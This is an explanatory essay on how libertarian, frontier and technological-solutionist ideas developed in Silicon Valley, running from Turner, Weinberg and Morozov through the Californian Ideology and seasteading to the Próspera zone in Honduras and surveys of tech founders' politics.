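# Libertarian and frontier ideas in Silicon Valley and the belief in technical fixes for social problems

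## What are libertarianism, the frontier idea and technological solutionism?

Silicon Valley is the region south of San Francisco where many of the world's largest technology companies and their investors are based. Since the 1990s, writers have said its leaders share an outlook: they distrust government, see technology as a new frontier, and expect engineers to solve problems that other people would ask legislatures to solve. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named one version of this outlook the Californian Ideology in 1995, and commentators now apply similar descriptions to the people who build artificial intelligence (AI). The outlook combines three ideas with separate origins, and a person can hold any one without the others. Libertarianism is a political philosophy, the frontier idea comes from a theory about the American West, and technological solutionism takes much of its vocabulary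 from the director of a government nuclear laboratory.

### Libertarianism

Libertarianism is the political view that individual liberty and property come first and that the state should do little beyond protecting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Libertarianism*, libertarians treat coercion as the opposite of freedom. They hold officials to the same standard as everyone else, so if a private citizen may not do something to you without your consent, neither may the state. Most conclude that the law may stop people from infringing the liberty of others but may not force them to serve other people's good, or even their own. This rules out redistributive taxation. It also rules out many forms of economic regulation, because libertarians take the freedom to make contracts and choose an occupation as seriously as the freedom to choose a religion.

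The best-known libertarian account of how much the state should do is the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a territory without government, where people pay private associations to protect their rights. The largest association is the most valuable to join because its members can deal safely with the most people, so one association comes to dominate. It then forbids new competitors because their ways of judging disputes would put its members at risk. It also protects people who never joined, and may charge them for this. Nozick argued that the association thereby becomes a state without violating anyone's rights. He thought this "minimal state" should enforce rights and do nothing more, and he considered taxing people to redistribute their earnings morally on a par with forced labour.

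Some libertarians think Nozick conceded too much, and argue that a dominant association has no right to ban its rivals. Some left-libertarians agree with him that people own themselves, but hold that land and other natural resources belong to everybody, so anyone who claims them owes everyone else compensation. "Right-wing" is therefore a poor synonym for "libertarian", also because libertarians tend to favour open borders and sexual freedom.

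A dislike of business regulation is often called libertarianism too, but it is much more common than the philosophy and fits with most kinds of politics. Someone can think a licensing rule is stupid, or that regulators move too slowly for software, and still want public schools, a progressive income tax and a large army. A fairly good way to tell the two apart is to check whether the person also opposes favours to business. In one common libertarian argument, the state must act as an impartial referee, so such favours are as illegitimate as burdens on business. A company that lobbies against a safety rule and for a subsidy in the same year is not applying a libertarian principle. Opposition to a particular regulation is therefore weak evidence of libertarianism until we know what the same person thinks about taxes, welfare and public contracts.

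### The frontier idea

The frontier idea is the belief that freedom and progress come from opening new territory, physical or technical, beyond the reach of existing institutions. Its classic source is the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's essay *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893). Turner began with a bulletin of the 1890 census, which reported that settlement in the West had become so scattered that no frontier line remained. By "frontier" he meant roughly the outer edge of settlement, where the census counted two or more people per square mile, and the country just beyond it. He proposed that the steady retreat of this edge and the "free land" beyond it explained how America had developed.

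In Turner's account, settlers arrive with the habits and institutions of an older society, but the wilderness is too strong for them and they fall back on a simple life organised around the family. There they acquire an "antipathy to control" and come to see the tax-gatherer as an agent of oppression. They then build new institutions that differ from the ones they left, and the process starts over each time the frontier moves west. Turner credited this process with American democracy and individualism, and with habits of mind that included a "practical, inventive turn of mind, quick to find expedients". He called each frontier "a gate of escape from the bondage of the past" in the essay's closing pages, which Lumen Learning reprints.

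He also blamed frontier individualism for lax business honour, reckless banking and the spoils system, under which politicians gave public jobs to their supporters, and he wrote that it pressed liberty "beyond its proper bounds". Later enthusiasts have tended to leave out these criticisms.

The most serious objection to Turner's thesis is that the land was inhabited. Turner called the land free and placed the frontier at the "meeting point between savagery and civilization", but he also wrote that settlers and soldiers won each frontier through a series of Indian wars. According to a 2019 essay in the Athenaeum Review, most white Americans of his day agreed with his talk of savagery, and historians took decades to question it seriously. In *Making Indians Disappear*, published in Tribal College Journal, a Native American historian concludes that the thesis has little if any value for those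 who write tribal history. The date Turner gave for the frontier's closing is also doubtful, because the government granted final title to more homesteads between 1900 and 1920 than in the previous forty years, according to the Athenaeum Review.

Another objection is that western settlement depended on the state at nearly every step, which bears more directly on the politics people draw from the frontier story. *The Unfinished Nation*, by Brinkley, summarises the newer historians' view that pioneers relied on subsidised railroads to reach their markets, on federal troops for protection and later on government dams and canals for water. Turner had already described much of this. He mentioned the railroad land grants and the Army, argued that national power grew as frontier states joined the Union, and described frontiersmen who resented the government but kept asking for its help.

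Settlers were also less solitary than the legend suggests. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Garcia (2024), in *The Moral Values of "Rugged Individualism"*, compared American counties by how long each had been on the frontier. They connect frontier history with a distinctive American individualism, which gives Turner some support. But they argue that settlers benefited from cooperation as well as self-reliance, and that strong local loyalties sustained this cooperation. In the culture they describe, people look after their own group and are wary of wider obligations.

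Even if the frontier story is bad history, it can still persuade people to seek freedom by leaving. Political writers call this "exit", which means leaving an institution or building a rival to it instead of trying to change it from within. Turner thought free land had run out for good, but he also predicted that American energy would "continually demand a wider field for its exercise". People could use that prediction to argue that a new technology was the next frontier.

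### The technological fix

A technological fix is a technical device used to reduce a social problem without first changing people's behaviour or institutions. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) says the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the phrase in 1965. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research centre in Tennessee, set out the case for such fixes in 1966.

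Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard to solve because they arise when many people individually behave in ways that harm society. The usual solution requires persuading or compelling all of them to act differently, and people are slow to give up an immediate benefit for a distant common good. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that mobilising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore asked how far society could get around social problems by turning them into technical ones.

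One of Weinberg's examples was Southern California's water shortage. The traditional remedy was to take water from Northern California by aqueduct. The "social engineer", Weinberg's name for anyone who works through law, education or moral appeal, would tell people to use less water, or to stay in the Midwest, where it was plentiful. The technologist doubts that they will listen, and also asks what right anybody has to deny them green lawns and swimming pools if there is an alternative. Weinberg's alternative was to desalinate seawater with cheap nuclear power, so that nobody would have to give up water or change their habits. He expected large plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually water cheap enough for farming, at under ten cents per thousand gallons.

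Weinberg also praised the intrauterine device, because a woman who uses it decides about contraception once instead of every day. He endorsed Ralph Nader's point that safer cars would cut road deaths sooner than lessons in careful driving, and he suggested that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing yet to a fix for war. He also listed some fixes he called "really fanciful", including one that critics often cite, which was to give air conditioners to Black families in Watts, the Los Angeles district where riots broke out in 1965, on the theory that hot weather causes riots.

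He conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that the peace imposed by the bomb was fragile. "Technology will never replace social engineering", he told his critics, but it would give reformers more options and more time. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he was cautious when writing for social scientists but optimistic when addressing engineering graduates.

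Nothing in Weinberg's argument is libertarian. He ended by urging the federal government to apply its laboratories, contractors and engineering schools to social problems, and the desalting plants he had in mind would have cost about four billion dollars a year in public money.

### Solutionism

Technological solutionism is critics' name for the habit of treating complex social questions as defined problems that have a technical solution. The writer Evgeny Morozov criticised this habit in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), nearly half a century after Weinberg had recommended technical fixes as a method. In a passage that Policy Options has republished, Morozov defined solutionism as the ideology behind recasting complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm can optimise. He took the word from architecture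 and urban planning and called it "unabashedly pejorative".

Morozov insisted that solutionism was more than a new name for the technological fix. He argued that solutionists misunderstand the problem itself, whereas critics of fixes complain that the tool does not suit the problem. He also thought that some of what solutionists want to remove, such as inefficiency or ambiguity in politics, is useful. The Wilson Quarterly's *Technological Fixes* recounts one proposal he criticized, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's idea that Facebook could widen people's interest in the world by recommending friendly strangers in distant countries. Morozov thought this treated a matter of culture, psychology and sometimes xenophobia as a shortage of introductions. He argued similarly that online courses may transmit facts well but address a different problem if education means learning to think critically,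 and that because they are cheap, they can draw support away from harder reforms.

"I have no problem with technological solutions to social problems", he told The Daily Beast. His concern was who carried them out and what politics came with them. A smart fork that warns people when they eat too fast makes obesity the eater's responsibility and leaves the food industry as it is.

Reviewers found the label too loose. Daniel Castro wrote *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed* (2013) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours wider use of technology. He took solutionism to mean the belief that the world needs fixing, which would make Morozov, who opposes it, a critic of practically everyone. This misrepresents the definition, which concerns how people describe problems and doesn't condemn the wish to solve them. Castro's example is harder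 to dismiss. Morozov had praised a radio whose sound gets worse as the household uses more electricity, and Castro pointed out that a gadget meant to make people notice their energy use looks very much like solutionism.

Friendlier readers also had trouble separating solutionism from ordinary problem-solving, and the concept explains nothing if it covers every use of technology. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview with Morozov, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll asked whether humans are solutionist by nature, and he granted that solutionism is part of normal problem-solving. When she raised the timed safe in which he locked his phone and internet cable so that he could write, he admitted that one could call it a privatised answer to a problem that Google and Facebook had helped to create. Audrey Watters, in her Hack Education review, *To Save Everything, Click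 Here*, agreed with most of the book but wanted to know how to tell solutionism from the ordinary tinkering of teachers and students.

Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, call Morozov's definition of solutionism "bloated" because it includes judgements about motive and economics. They remove these judgements and distinguish between two terms. A techno-fix leaves social norms alone, as an electric car does, while techno-solutionism uses technology to change norms, as a plan to run a whole city on data would. Critics may still attack either one, but they have to give reasons. However, these definitions depart from common usage. Most people would call the smart fork solutionist, but under these definitions it could easily count as a techno-fix.

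The other repair keeps Morozov's point about problems and makes it possible to check. Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, studied the Dutch government's contact-tracing app using official documents, press conferences and parliamentary debates from 2020. In April, ministers wanted an app because the municipal health services could not keep up with tracing infected people's contacts by phone. By the time the app was released in the autumn, officials were presenting it as the solution to a different problem, that manual tracing was too slow and missed people. Nobody had relieved the overworked tracers, whose difficulty Siffels and Sharon call an "orphan problem".

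A changed aim is not enough to show solutionism, since governments ought to learn as they go. Siffels and Sharon therefore also ask whether officials deliberated carefully about the problem and weighed alternatives to an app, and find that they did not. The label applies only when the record shows that people fitted the problem to a device they had already chosen, without seriously considering other remedies. Weinberg had noticed the same mechanism and rather liked it. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not offered a neat answer.

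### Three claims to keep apart

The argument has since moved to AI. AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems act as their designers or users intend. AI governance is the laws, institutions and company rules that govern how people build and use AI. Someone who fears dangerous AI can work on either. Critics who suspect Silicon Valley of preferring technical fixes to politics now see the same preference in its interest in alignment.

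Writers on this subject usually make three claims and often slide from one to the next. Ifri (2025), a French foreign-policy institute, moves within a few lines from the political rise of Silicon Valley's "most radical players" to a techno-libertarian era, then to techno-solutionism, which it calls the common foundation of most of the technology elite. Each step may be right but needs its own support.

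Surveys can test whether people in Silicon Valley hold these ideas, provided researchers specify whether they are studying founders, investors or employees, and distinguish libertarianism from impatience with regulators. A few famous manifestos are not enough evidence of what people there believe.

The history above gives some reason to doubt that libertarian and frontier ideas cause a preference for technical fixes. Weinberg loved such fixes and wanted the government to build them. Sætra and Selinger's examples of solutionism include Cybersyn, a computer system for managing the Chilean economy, which a socialist government commissioned in the early 1970s. Morozov listed earlier thinkers who had resisted this kind of planning, and allowed that some might add Friedrich Hayek, an economist whom libertarians revere. Libertarian beliefs might still lead people to prefer engineering solutions,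 but so might an engineer's training or having a product to sell.

These ideas could shape how AI developers treat risk even if libertarians weren't especially fond of technology. A developer might resist an AI law simply because she distrusts the state. She might also resist it because it would cost her company money or because she thinks the danger is small, and her public statement could be much the same in all three cases.

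## How did these ideas take hold in Silicon Valley?

The frontier idea entered American science policy as an argument for public spending, before anyone used the name Silicon Valley. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, sent the President a report on peacetime research titled *Science: The Endless Frontier*. Bush (1945) described science as "a largely unexplored hinterland" for pioneers with the right tools. He wrote that it was basic American policy for the government to open up new frontiers, and that paying for research was the modern way to do it.

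Bush reasoned that new industries, medicines and weapons all depend on basic research, which companies and government departments seldom did. Universities did it, but they had little money. Industry and government had more than doubled their research spending during the 1930s, to $309 million a year, while universities had reached only $31 million. He wanted Congress to pay for university research through a new agency that would answer to elected officials but leave universities in control of their staff and methods. Carnegie Science, the research institution Bush headed, considers this plan the template for American science policy for the rest of the century.

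By the time Congress founded the National Science Foundation in 1950, the armed forces were already funding far more research. Military contracts built up Stanford's engineering laboratories, and in the early 1960s the government bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms produced, for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo programme. An engineer could spend a career on public money without an official ever telling him what to study, which may be one reason so many people later forgot that the government had paid for the work.

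### Communes and computers

In 1964, student protesters at Berkeley hung computer punch cards around their necks to show how the university treated them. Thirty years later, many Americans thought of the computer as a tool of personal freedom. The media historian Fred Turner (not the Turner of the frontier thesis) explained the change in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), mostly by following Stewart Brand and the people he brought together.

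Brand began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 for readers moving to communes. He listed books, stoves, farm tools and a Hewlett-Packard calculator. In his statement of purpose he complained about power exercised from a distance by government, big business, schools and churches, and promised to promote tools for "intimate, personal power" rather than proposing to reform the government. Fred Turner distinguishes the New Left, which organised and marched, from the "New Communalists", who regarded politics as part of the problem and hoped to change society by changing their own minds and surroundings. Their favourite theorists included Norbert Wiener, whose cybernetics grew out of wartime research on anti-aircraft guns, so some of the counterculture's ideas came from the military laboratories it despised.

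Most of the communes failed within a few years. Fred Turner writes that where members rejected formal rules, charismatic men tended to take charge, and women did the cooking. But Brand's network survived and moved online. In 1985 he co-founded the WELL, an early electronic forum. Kevin Kelly, who had edited one of Brand's magazines, became executive editor of *Wired* when it started in 1993.

Richard Barbrook, co-author of the Californian Ideology essay, accepts this history. In the interview that Schneider (2023) published as *Polemic Becomes Canon*, he praised Fred Turner for showing that *Wired*'s editors came from a part of the counterculture that had never been on the left. He added that the *Catalog* had ignored the Vietnam War and trade unions. Turner's evidence clearly shows how a vocabulary spread from communes to magazines, but it shows less about the chip engineers and investors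 who were already in the Valley, most of whom had never lived in a commune.

### Three claims about cyberspace

John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, met the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor through the WELL. Federal agents looking for hackers had questioned both of them and seemed to understand very little about computers. In his 1990 essay *Crime and Puzzlement*, Barlow compared cyberspace to the nineteenth-century West because it was vast, unmapped and legally ambiguous. That July he, Kapor and the programmer John Gilmore founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

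The founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation held that the Constitution protects people online as it does elsewhere, and they went to court to prove it. They backed a lawsuit by Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher whose computers the Secret Service had seized, and in 1993 a federal judge ruled for the company. This civil-liberties argument relied on the state's own judges and was narrower than the foundation's name suggests, since "frontier" evokes settlers who want the government to leave them alone.

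In 1994, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank close to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, published *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*. The investor Esther Dyson, the writers George Gilder and Alvin Toffler, and Ronald Reagan's former science adviser George Keyworth wrote it. The paper argued that industrial society had needed large bureaucracies but a knowledge economy would not, so government would inevitably shrink, perhaps by half or more. It still called on the government to define property rights in cyberspace, deregulate telecommunications, and let companies write off their equipment faster against tax.

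Barlow went further in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which he wrote in Davos on 8 February 1996. President Clinton signed a telecommunications law the same day that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. "You have no sovereignty where we gather", Barlow told the governments of the industrial world. He said they had no moral right to rule cyberspace and no effective way to do so, and he promised that its inhabitants would deal with real wrongs by their own methods.

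Writers often quote the *Magna Carta* and the *Declaration* together, but the two disagree about property, a central concern for most libertarians. Dyson and her co-authors wanted the government to define and enforce property rights. Barlow said that legal concepts of property did not apply to cyberspace because they were based on matter, and cyberspace had none.

The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997 on First Amendment grounds, not on Barlow's theory of sovereignty, in a case where the EFF was one of the plaintiffs. The law that had provoked the *Declaration* also contained Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Social media companies later grew under this protection, which is one of the internet industry's most valuable legal privileges.

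### The Californian Ideology

In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Barbrook and Andy Cameron wanted to explain how hippies and free-market conservatives, who ought to have been enemies, had come to share a view of the future. They taught at the University of Westminster in London and published the essay in the arts and politics magazine *Mute* five months before Barlow went to Davos.

These ideas started with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who predicted in the 1960s that new technology would by itself overthrow big business and big government. Encouraged by this, West Coast radicals set up community radio stations and home-brew computer clubs. By the 1990s some of them owned technology companies. Barbrook and Cameron placed them in a "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and other skilled workers who were well paid and had a lot of control over their working day but depended on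 fixed-term contracts. These workers had inherited the counterculture's ideas about freedom and sold their skills in a market, so an ideology that praised both freedom and markets suited them.

The two halves implied different futures, however. Barbrook and Cameron associated one with the writer Howard Rheingold, who hoped for an "electronic agora" where people would share information freely and govern themselves directly. They found the other in *Wired* and among Gingrich's advisers, who expected an electronic marketplace where everybody could become an entrepreneur.

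Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change, made it easier to combine these ideas. People who expected networks to dissolve the old institutions did not have to choose between the agora, a space for public debate, and the marketplace. Determinism also made the market look like a force of nature, so a government that interfered with it would only hurt itself. On this view, arguing about the future in a legislature was "a waste of breath", in Barbrook and Cameron's phrase, because technology and markets would settle it.

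In "The Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron wrote that many members of the "virtual class" would like to believe that new technology will solve America's social, racial and economic problems without any sacrifices on their part. They saw the same wish in artificial intelligence, which they interpreted as a search for a slave who would never rebel. They compared this to Thomas Jefferson's use of a "dumb waiter" at his house to reduce his contact with his slaves. But they gave no evidence about why anyone actually worked on AI.

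### Who paid for the industry?

Barbrook and Cameron's best-supported charge is that an industry hostile to government owed its existence to government. They wrote that IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Federal money paid for California's irrigation, highways and universities, and Californian companies lived for decades on contracts for planes, missiles and electronics. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, Californian companies had "no ideological qualms" about joining a state-sponsored cartel. The cartel was presumably Sematech, a consortium that had about half its costs paid by the Pentagon from 1987.

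Some of their examples are weaker, such as the British government's grant for Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, which he never finished. Public money can also start an industry without officials being the right people to run it afterwards. And a libertarian can reply that private investors would have spent the money better if the government had not taxed it away, though nobody can test that. But the record does refute the claim that a few bold individuals created the computer industry out of nothing.

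"The Californian Ideology" recommended Minitel, a French network that became popular because the nationalised telephone company gave away the terminals. That recommendation has aged badly. Minitel closed in 2012, long after most of its users had left for the internet, whose early development the US government had funded. Barbrook told Schneider that a European Minitel could have led to a different outcome, though he admitted that the national telephone monopolies would have found it very hard to cooperate.

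### Replies and second thoughts

Louis Rossetto, a co-founder of *Wired*, accused Barbrook and Cameron of "profound ignorance of economics" and of clinging to failed nineteenth-century theories. Gary Kamiya, writing in *Salon*, accepted their main points but ridiculed the suggestion that high-tech libertarianism was a revival of racism. He had reason to, since Barbrook and Cameron called the technology industries "an integral part of this racist Republican coalition" without offering voting figures, and Santa Clara County, at the centre of Silicon Valley, had voted for Bill Clinton in 1992. Barbrook remembers that the mockery of Jefferson annoyed Rossetto and Rheingold most.

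According to the publisher's summary of Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), a twentieth-anniversary edition, Silicon Valley's boosters had dismissed the pair as "looney lefties", but the corporate takeover of the internet and the exposure of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency later proved them right. The corporate takeover does support them. Uluorta and Quill (2022) argue in *The Californian Ideology Revisited* that the marketplace they had described became an economy of large platforms that depend on surveillance, and that their agora turned into social media. The NSA's surveillance is an odd vindication, because the EFF's founders had feared this kind of government spying themselves.

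"The Californian Ideology" is a clever reading of *Wired* and similar publications, but it is too weak as evidence to be cited as a finding about what Silicon Valley believes. Barbrook told Schneider that he and Cameron had done no research in the Bay Area for the essay. They were too busy setting up a master's course, which they hoped the essay would advertise, so they worked from books, magazines and the internet. They borrowed the title from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*, and Barbrook said it no more described every Californian than Marx and Engels had described every German.

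Barbrook also said that almost all the people building the internet in London at the time read *The Guardian*, then a left-of-centre newspaper, and that they opposed privatising the health service. Yet they repeated the free-market opinions about the internet that they had learned from *Wired*, which Cameron thought was very strange. It is less strange if people can hold libertarian views only about their own trade. Whether a researcher counted them as libertarians or socialists would have depended on whether the questions were about internet regulation or hospitals.

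Barbrook does not believe the ideology causes very much, either. As a Marxist, he calls it an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of economic conditions. His students had read the essay and still left for what he called "ludicrously large salaries" during the dot-com boom. Anyone who uses the essay to show that ideas drive Silicon Valley therefore disagrees with its surviving author.

### Cyberlibertarianism

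Other critics prefer the term "cyberlibertarianism". In *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community* (1997), the political theorist Langdon Winner used it for an outlook that combines ecstatic enthusiasm for life lived through electronic media with right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and economics. His main example was the 1994 *Magna Carta*. Like Barbrook and Cameron, he found technological determinism in it, along with radical individualism, free-market economics and a promise that democratic community would follow.

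Winner's sharpest criticism was that the *Magna Carta* confused the liberty of a person with the liberty of an enormous firm. It described individual pioneers but then recommended allowing cable and telephone companies to collaborate. Winner wanted the people who would live with computer networks to have a say in their design, and he did not object to the networks themselves.

David Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism*, published in 2024, a year after his death, applied the word "cyberlibertarian" to many more people. In his account, it describes anyone who believes that governments cannot or should not regulate digital technology, even people who are not libertarians or are on the left. Golumbia found this belief among open-source programmers, progressive activists and digital-rights groups, including the EFF. He argued that, whatever they intend, they help the right by weakening the only institutions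 strong enough to restrain technology companies.

Golumbia's broader definition fits Barbrook's Londoners very well, while Winner's would exclude them. But Winner's is easier to check, because he named a text and the doctrines in it. Golumbia judged beliefs by whom they help, so he could treat a defence of encryption as right-wing even when the person making it wanted stricter regulation elsewhere. The EFF does not oppose all digital regulation, since it has campaigned for net neutrality rules and for privacy laws that would let people sue companies. Golumbia's defenders can point out that the EFF also defends Section 230, which greatly benefits the platforms.

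### From cyberspace to the sea

Some libertarians eventually lost confidence that the internet would free people from government. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, explained his change of mind in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, the online journal of a libertarian think tank. He wrote that PayPal's founders had wanted to create a world currency free from all government control. He now worried that online worlds were virtual, so any escape into them "may be more imaginary than real".

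Thiel spent his student years trying to persuade people, but decided that this did not work because "capitalism simply is not that popular with the crowd". The response to the 2008 financial crisis, which he expected to bring more debt and more government, ended his remaining hopes for politics. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible", he wrote. He concluded that libertarians should stop trying to win at politics and look for a way out of it, which new technology might provide in cyberspace, in outer space or on the oceans. He did not expect a libertarian future in space before the second half of the century, so he saw the sea as the realistic compromise.

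Readers objected most to a sentence in which Thiel said that "capitalist democracy" had become a contradiction in terms because of the growth in welfare recipients since 1920 and votes for women. He added a note saying that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone but had little hope that voting would make things better. He evidently did not give up on politics for good, as he has since become a large political donor.

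Thiel rejected one part of the Californian Ideology as Barbrook and Cameron had defined it. He warned against believing that technology has a will of its own or guarantees freedom, and described "a deadly race between politics and technology" that either might win. The people Barbrook and Cameron criticised thought politics was pointless because technology would prevail regardless, whereas Thiel thought politics was hopeless because voters would never choose what he wanted, so somebody had to build it without them. His reasoning is fairly close to Weinberg's argument that a technical fix needs far fewer people to agree than a reform does, although Weinberg gave the job to a federal laboratory and Thiel gave it to an entrepreneur.

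He meant the entrepreneur Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. Patri Friedman had co-founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 to promote self-governing communities on the ocean. Cavanaugh (2011), who interviewed Thiel for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, listed the institute among the causes Thiel had funded.

### The case for competing governments

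Friedman compared government to an industry with very little competition, because founding a new country usually takes a war or a revolution, and people who want to switch countries have to leave their jobs, houses and friends. He proposed that people could live at sea on floating modules and tow their homes to another community if they disliked the rules. In the essay that opened the same Cato Unbound issue, he argued that working examples would win over more people than advocacy could. They would also put pressure on existing governments to improve, which would benefit citizens who never moved.

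The idea has a precedent in academic economics. In 1956 Charles Tiebout proposed that households reveal what they want when they choose among towns with different taxes and services, and that towns can then supply it efficiently. His model assumes that people can move freely and know what each town offers, that there are many towns, and that no town's decisions affect its neighbours.

Defenders of private cities also argue that residents consent to how they are governed because they sign a contract before moving in, whereas nobody alive today signed the constitution they live under. Paul Romer, the economist who proposed "charter cities" for poor countries, made the related point that millions of people already leave badly governed countries for well-governed ones, often at great risk. He wanted them to have somewhere better to go without crossing a rich country's border.

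Critics reply that consent means little if people can refuse a new rule only by leaving. Customers of a private city cannot vote out the people who govern them, as citizens of a democracy can, and leaving is easier for people with savings and a good passport. Albert Hirschman, the economist whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate, observed that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an institution loses those most likely to improve it. In IPG Journal's *Die Freiheit der Reichen*, Svenja Blanke describes Latin America's new enclaves as places where technology billionaires want to set the rules without democratic control, and says that protections for tenants and consumers have already gone.

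Thiel would answer that ordinary voters have almost no control over their governments either. This is true of a single voter, but elections regularly remove governments. His answer also doesn't address people who live next to a private city and have signed no agreement with it, whom Tiebout's model excludes by assumption.

Seasteading has produced little for either side to study. Thiel himself told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the engineering was still far from feasible. French Polynesia signed a preliminary agreement with the Seasteading Institute that year, but it lapsed in 2018 after local opposition. In 2019 the Thai navy seized a floating cabin off Phuket whose owners had promoted it as a seastead.

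In *The Network State* (2022), Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, advised founders to start with an online community that shares a moral purpose rather than with land. Members would then pool money to buy land in many places, and the community would finally seek diplomatic recognition. It would publish a census on a blockchain to prove its population, income and property. Existing governments would still decide whether a network state counts as a state, and none has yet recognised one. In 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in a half-empty property development in Malaysia, where people who like the idea can live and study together under Malaysian law.

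### Próspera

The fullest test so far has taken place in Honduras. Romer had imagined that a trusted foreign government would guarantee the rules of a charter city, and in 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow something like it. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile history of the project, the Supreme Court struck down the law in October 2012 as a violation of national sovereignty, and in December Congress removed the four judges who had opposed it. In January 2013 Congress approved a very similar scheme for zones known as ZEDEs, by which time Romer had broken with the government.

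Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first zone to open. A company led by the financier Erick Brimen developed it. The zone has its own rules on taxes, commerce and courts. According to Tercera Información, its backers include venture funds led by Thiel and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Intercept (2024) cited a United Nations estimate that such zones could one day control 35 percent of Honduran territory.

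A left-wing government under Xiomara Castro took office in 2022, and Congress repealed the zone law that year. Before the full Supreme Court ruled on the zones, one of its chambers reportedly voted 3–2 against them. In *Honduran Supreme Court to Decide between Vindicating the Rule of Law*, Próspera protested that this preliminary ruling broke with the settled doctrine of "acquired rights", which protects investors from retroactive changes. In September 2024 the full court declared the zones' legal basis unconstitutional, although they had received fifty-year concessions, as Reuters reported in *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). Próspera's lawyers then called the court "stacked". The Astral Codex Ten post *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional* gives a more even account, in which conservatives had packed the court that approved the zones, and the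 left later filled the court that abolished them with its own supporters by the normal procedure. Neither ruling helps much in deciding whether the zones are a good idea.

After the repeal, the developers brought a claim against Honduras under a trade agreement between the United States and Central America, before a tribunal at the World Bank's investment court, ICSID. They originally sought $10.7 billion, nearly a third of the country's annual output. Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) argues that Honduras never finished repealing the constitutional provisions behind the zones. A researcher at the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment told Inside Climate News that the claim could hobble Honduras's finances (*In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*).

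The tribunal has so far refused to end the case early. In February 2025 it ruled that the developers did not have to go through the Honduran courts first, as Simson (2025) reported in *Honduras Loses Bid To Duck US Developer's $11B Claim*. In April 2026 it declined to hear Honduras's objections separately from the main dispute. According to Law360's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026), the investors now want $1.6 billion, though other organisations kept quoting the older, much larger figure. The case was still open in May 2026, when ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026) invited outsiders to apply to make submissions.

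The Honduran government has become more favourable to Próspera. Nasry Asfura, a conservative, became president in January 2026 and took Honduras back into ICSID, which Castro's government had left in 2024. His government wanted to restore "legal security" for investors, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), while Indigenous and human rights groups opposed the move. In early July Próspera announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). On 17 July Asfura's economic development secretary signed an agreement recognising Próspera as an intermediary with international investors.

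None of this has fixed Próspera's legal position. The zones "remain legally void", according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). In September, the state attorney's office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and its managers asked for talks with the government (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). In late 2026, the best-known exit project is still in business, but it depends on a president's goodwill and an international treaty. Próspera could lose that goodwill again if another left-wing government is elected.

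Pineda (2026) wrote in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, that the July agreement broke up national sovereignty for the benefit of a few rich investors. He also objected that Próspera would promote investment, including in data centres, without consulting the Garífuna people at Satuyé in La Ceiba, which he describes as Indigenous territory. Indigenous leaders in La Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras, made the same complaint in July about a different company's proposed "tech park", according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026).

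## How libertarian are the people who run technology companies?

Peter Thiel and the backers of Próspera are unusual even among technology investors, so their opinions are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed hundreds of technology founders about their politics. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018) reported that most were Democrats who wanted higher taxes on the rich and less regulation of business. Fewer than a quarter agreed with a plain statement of libertarian philosophy.

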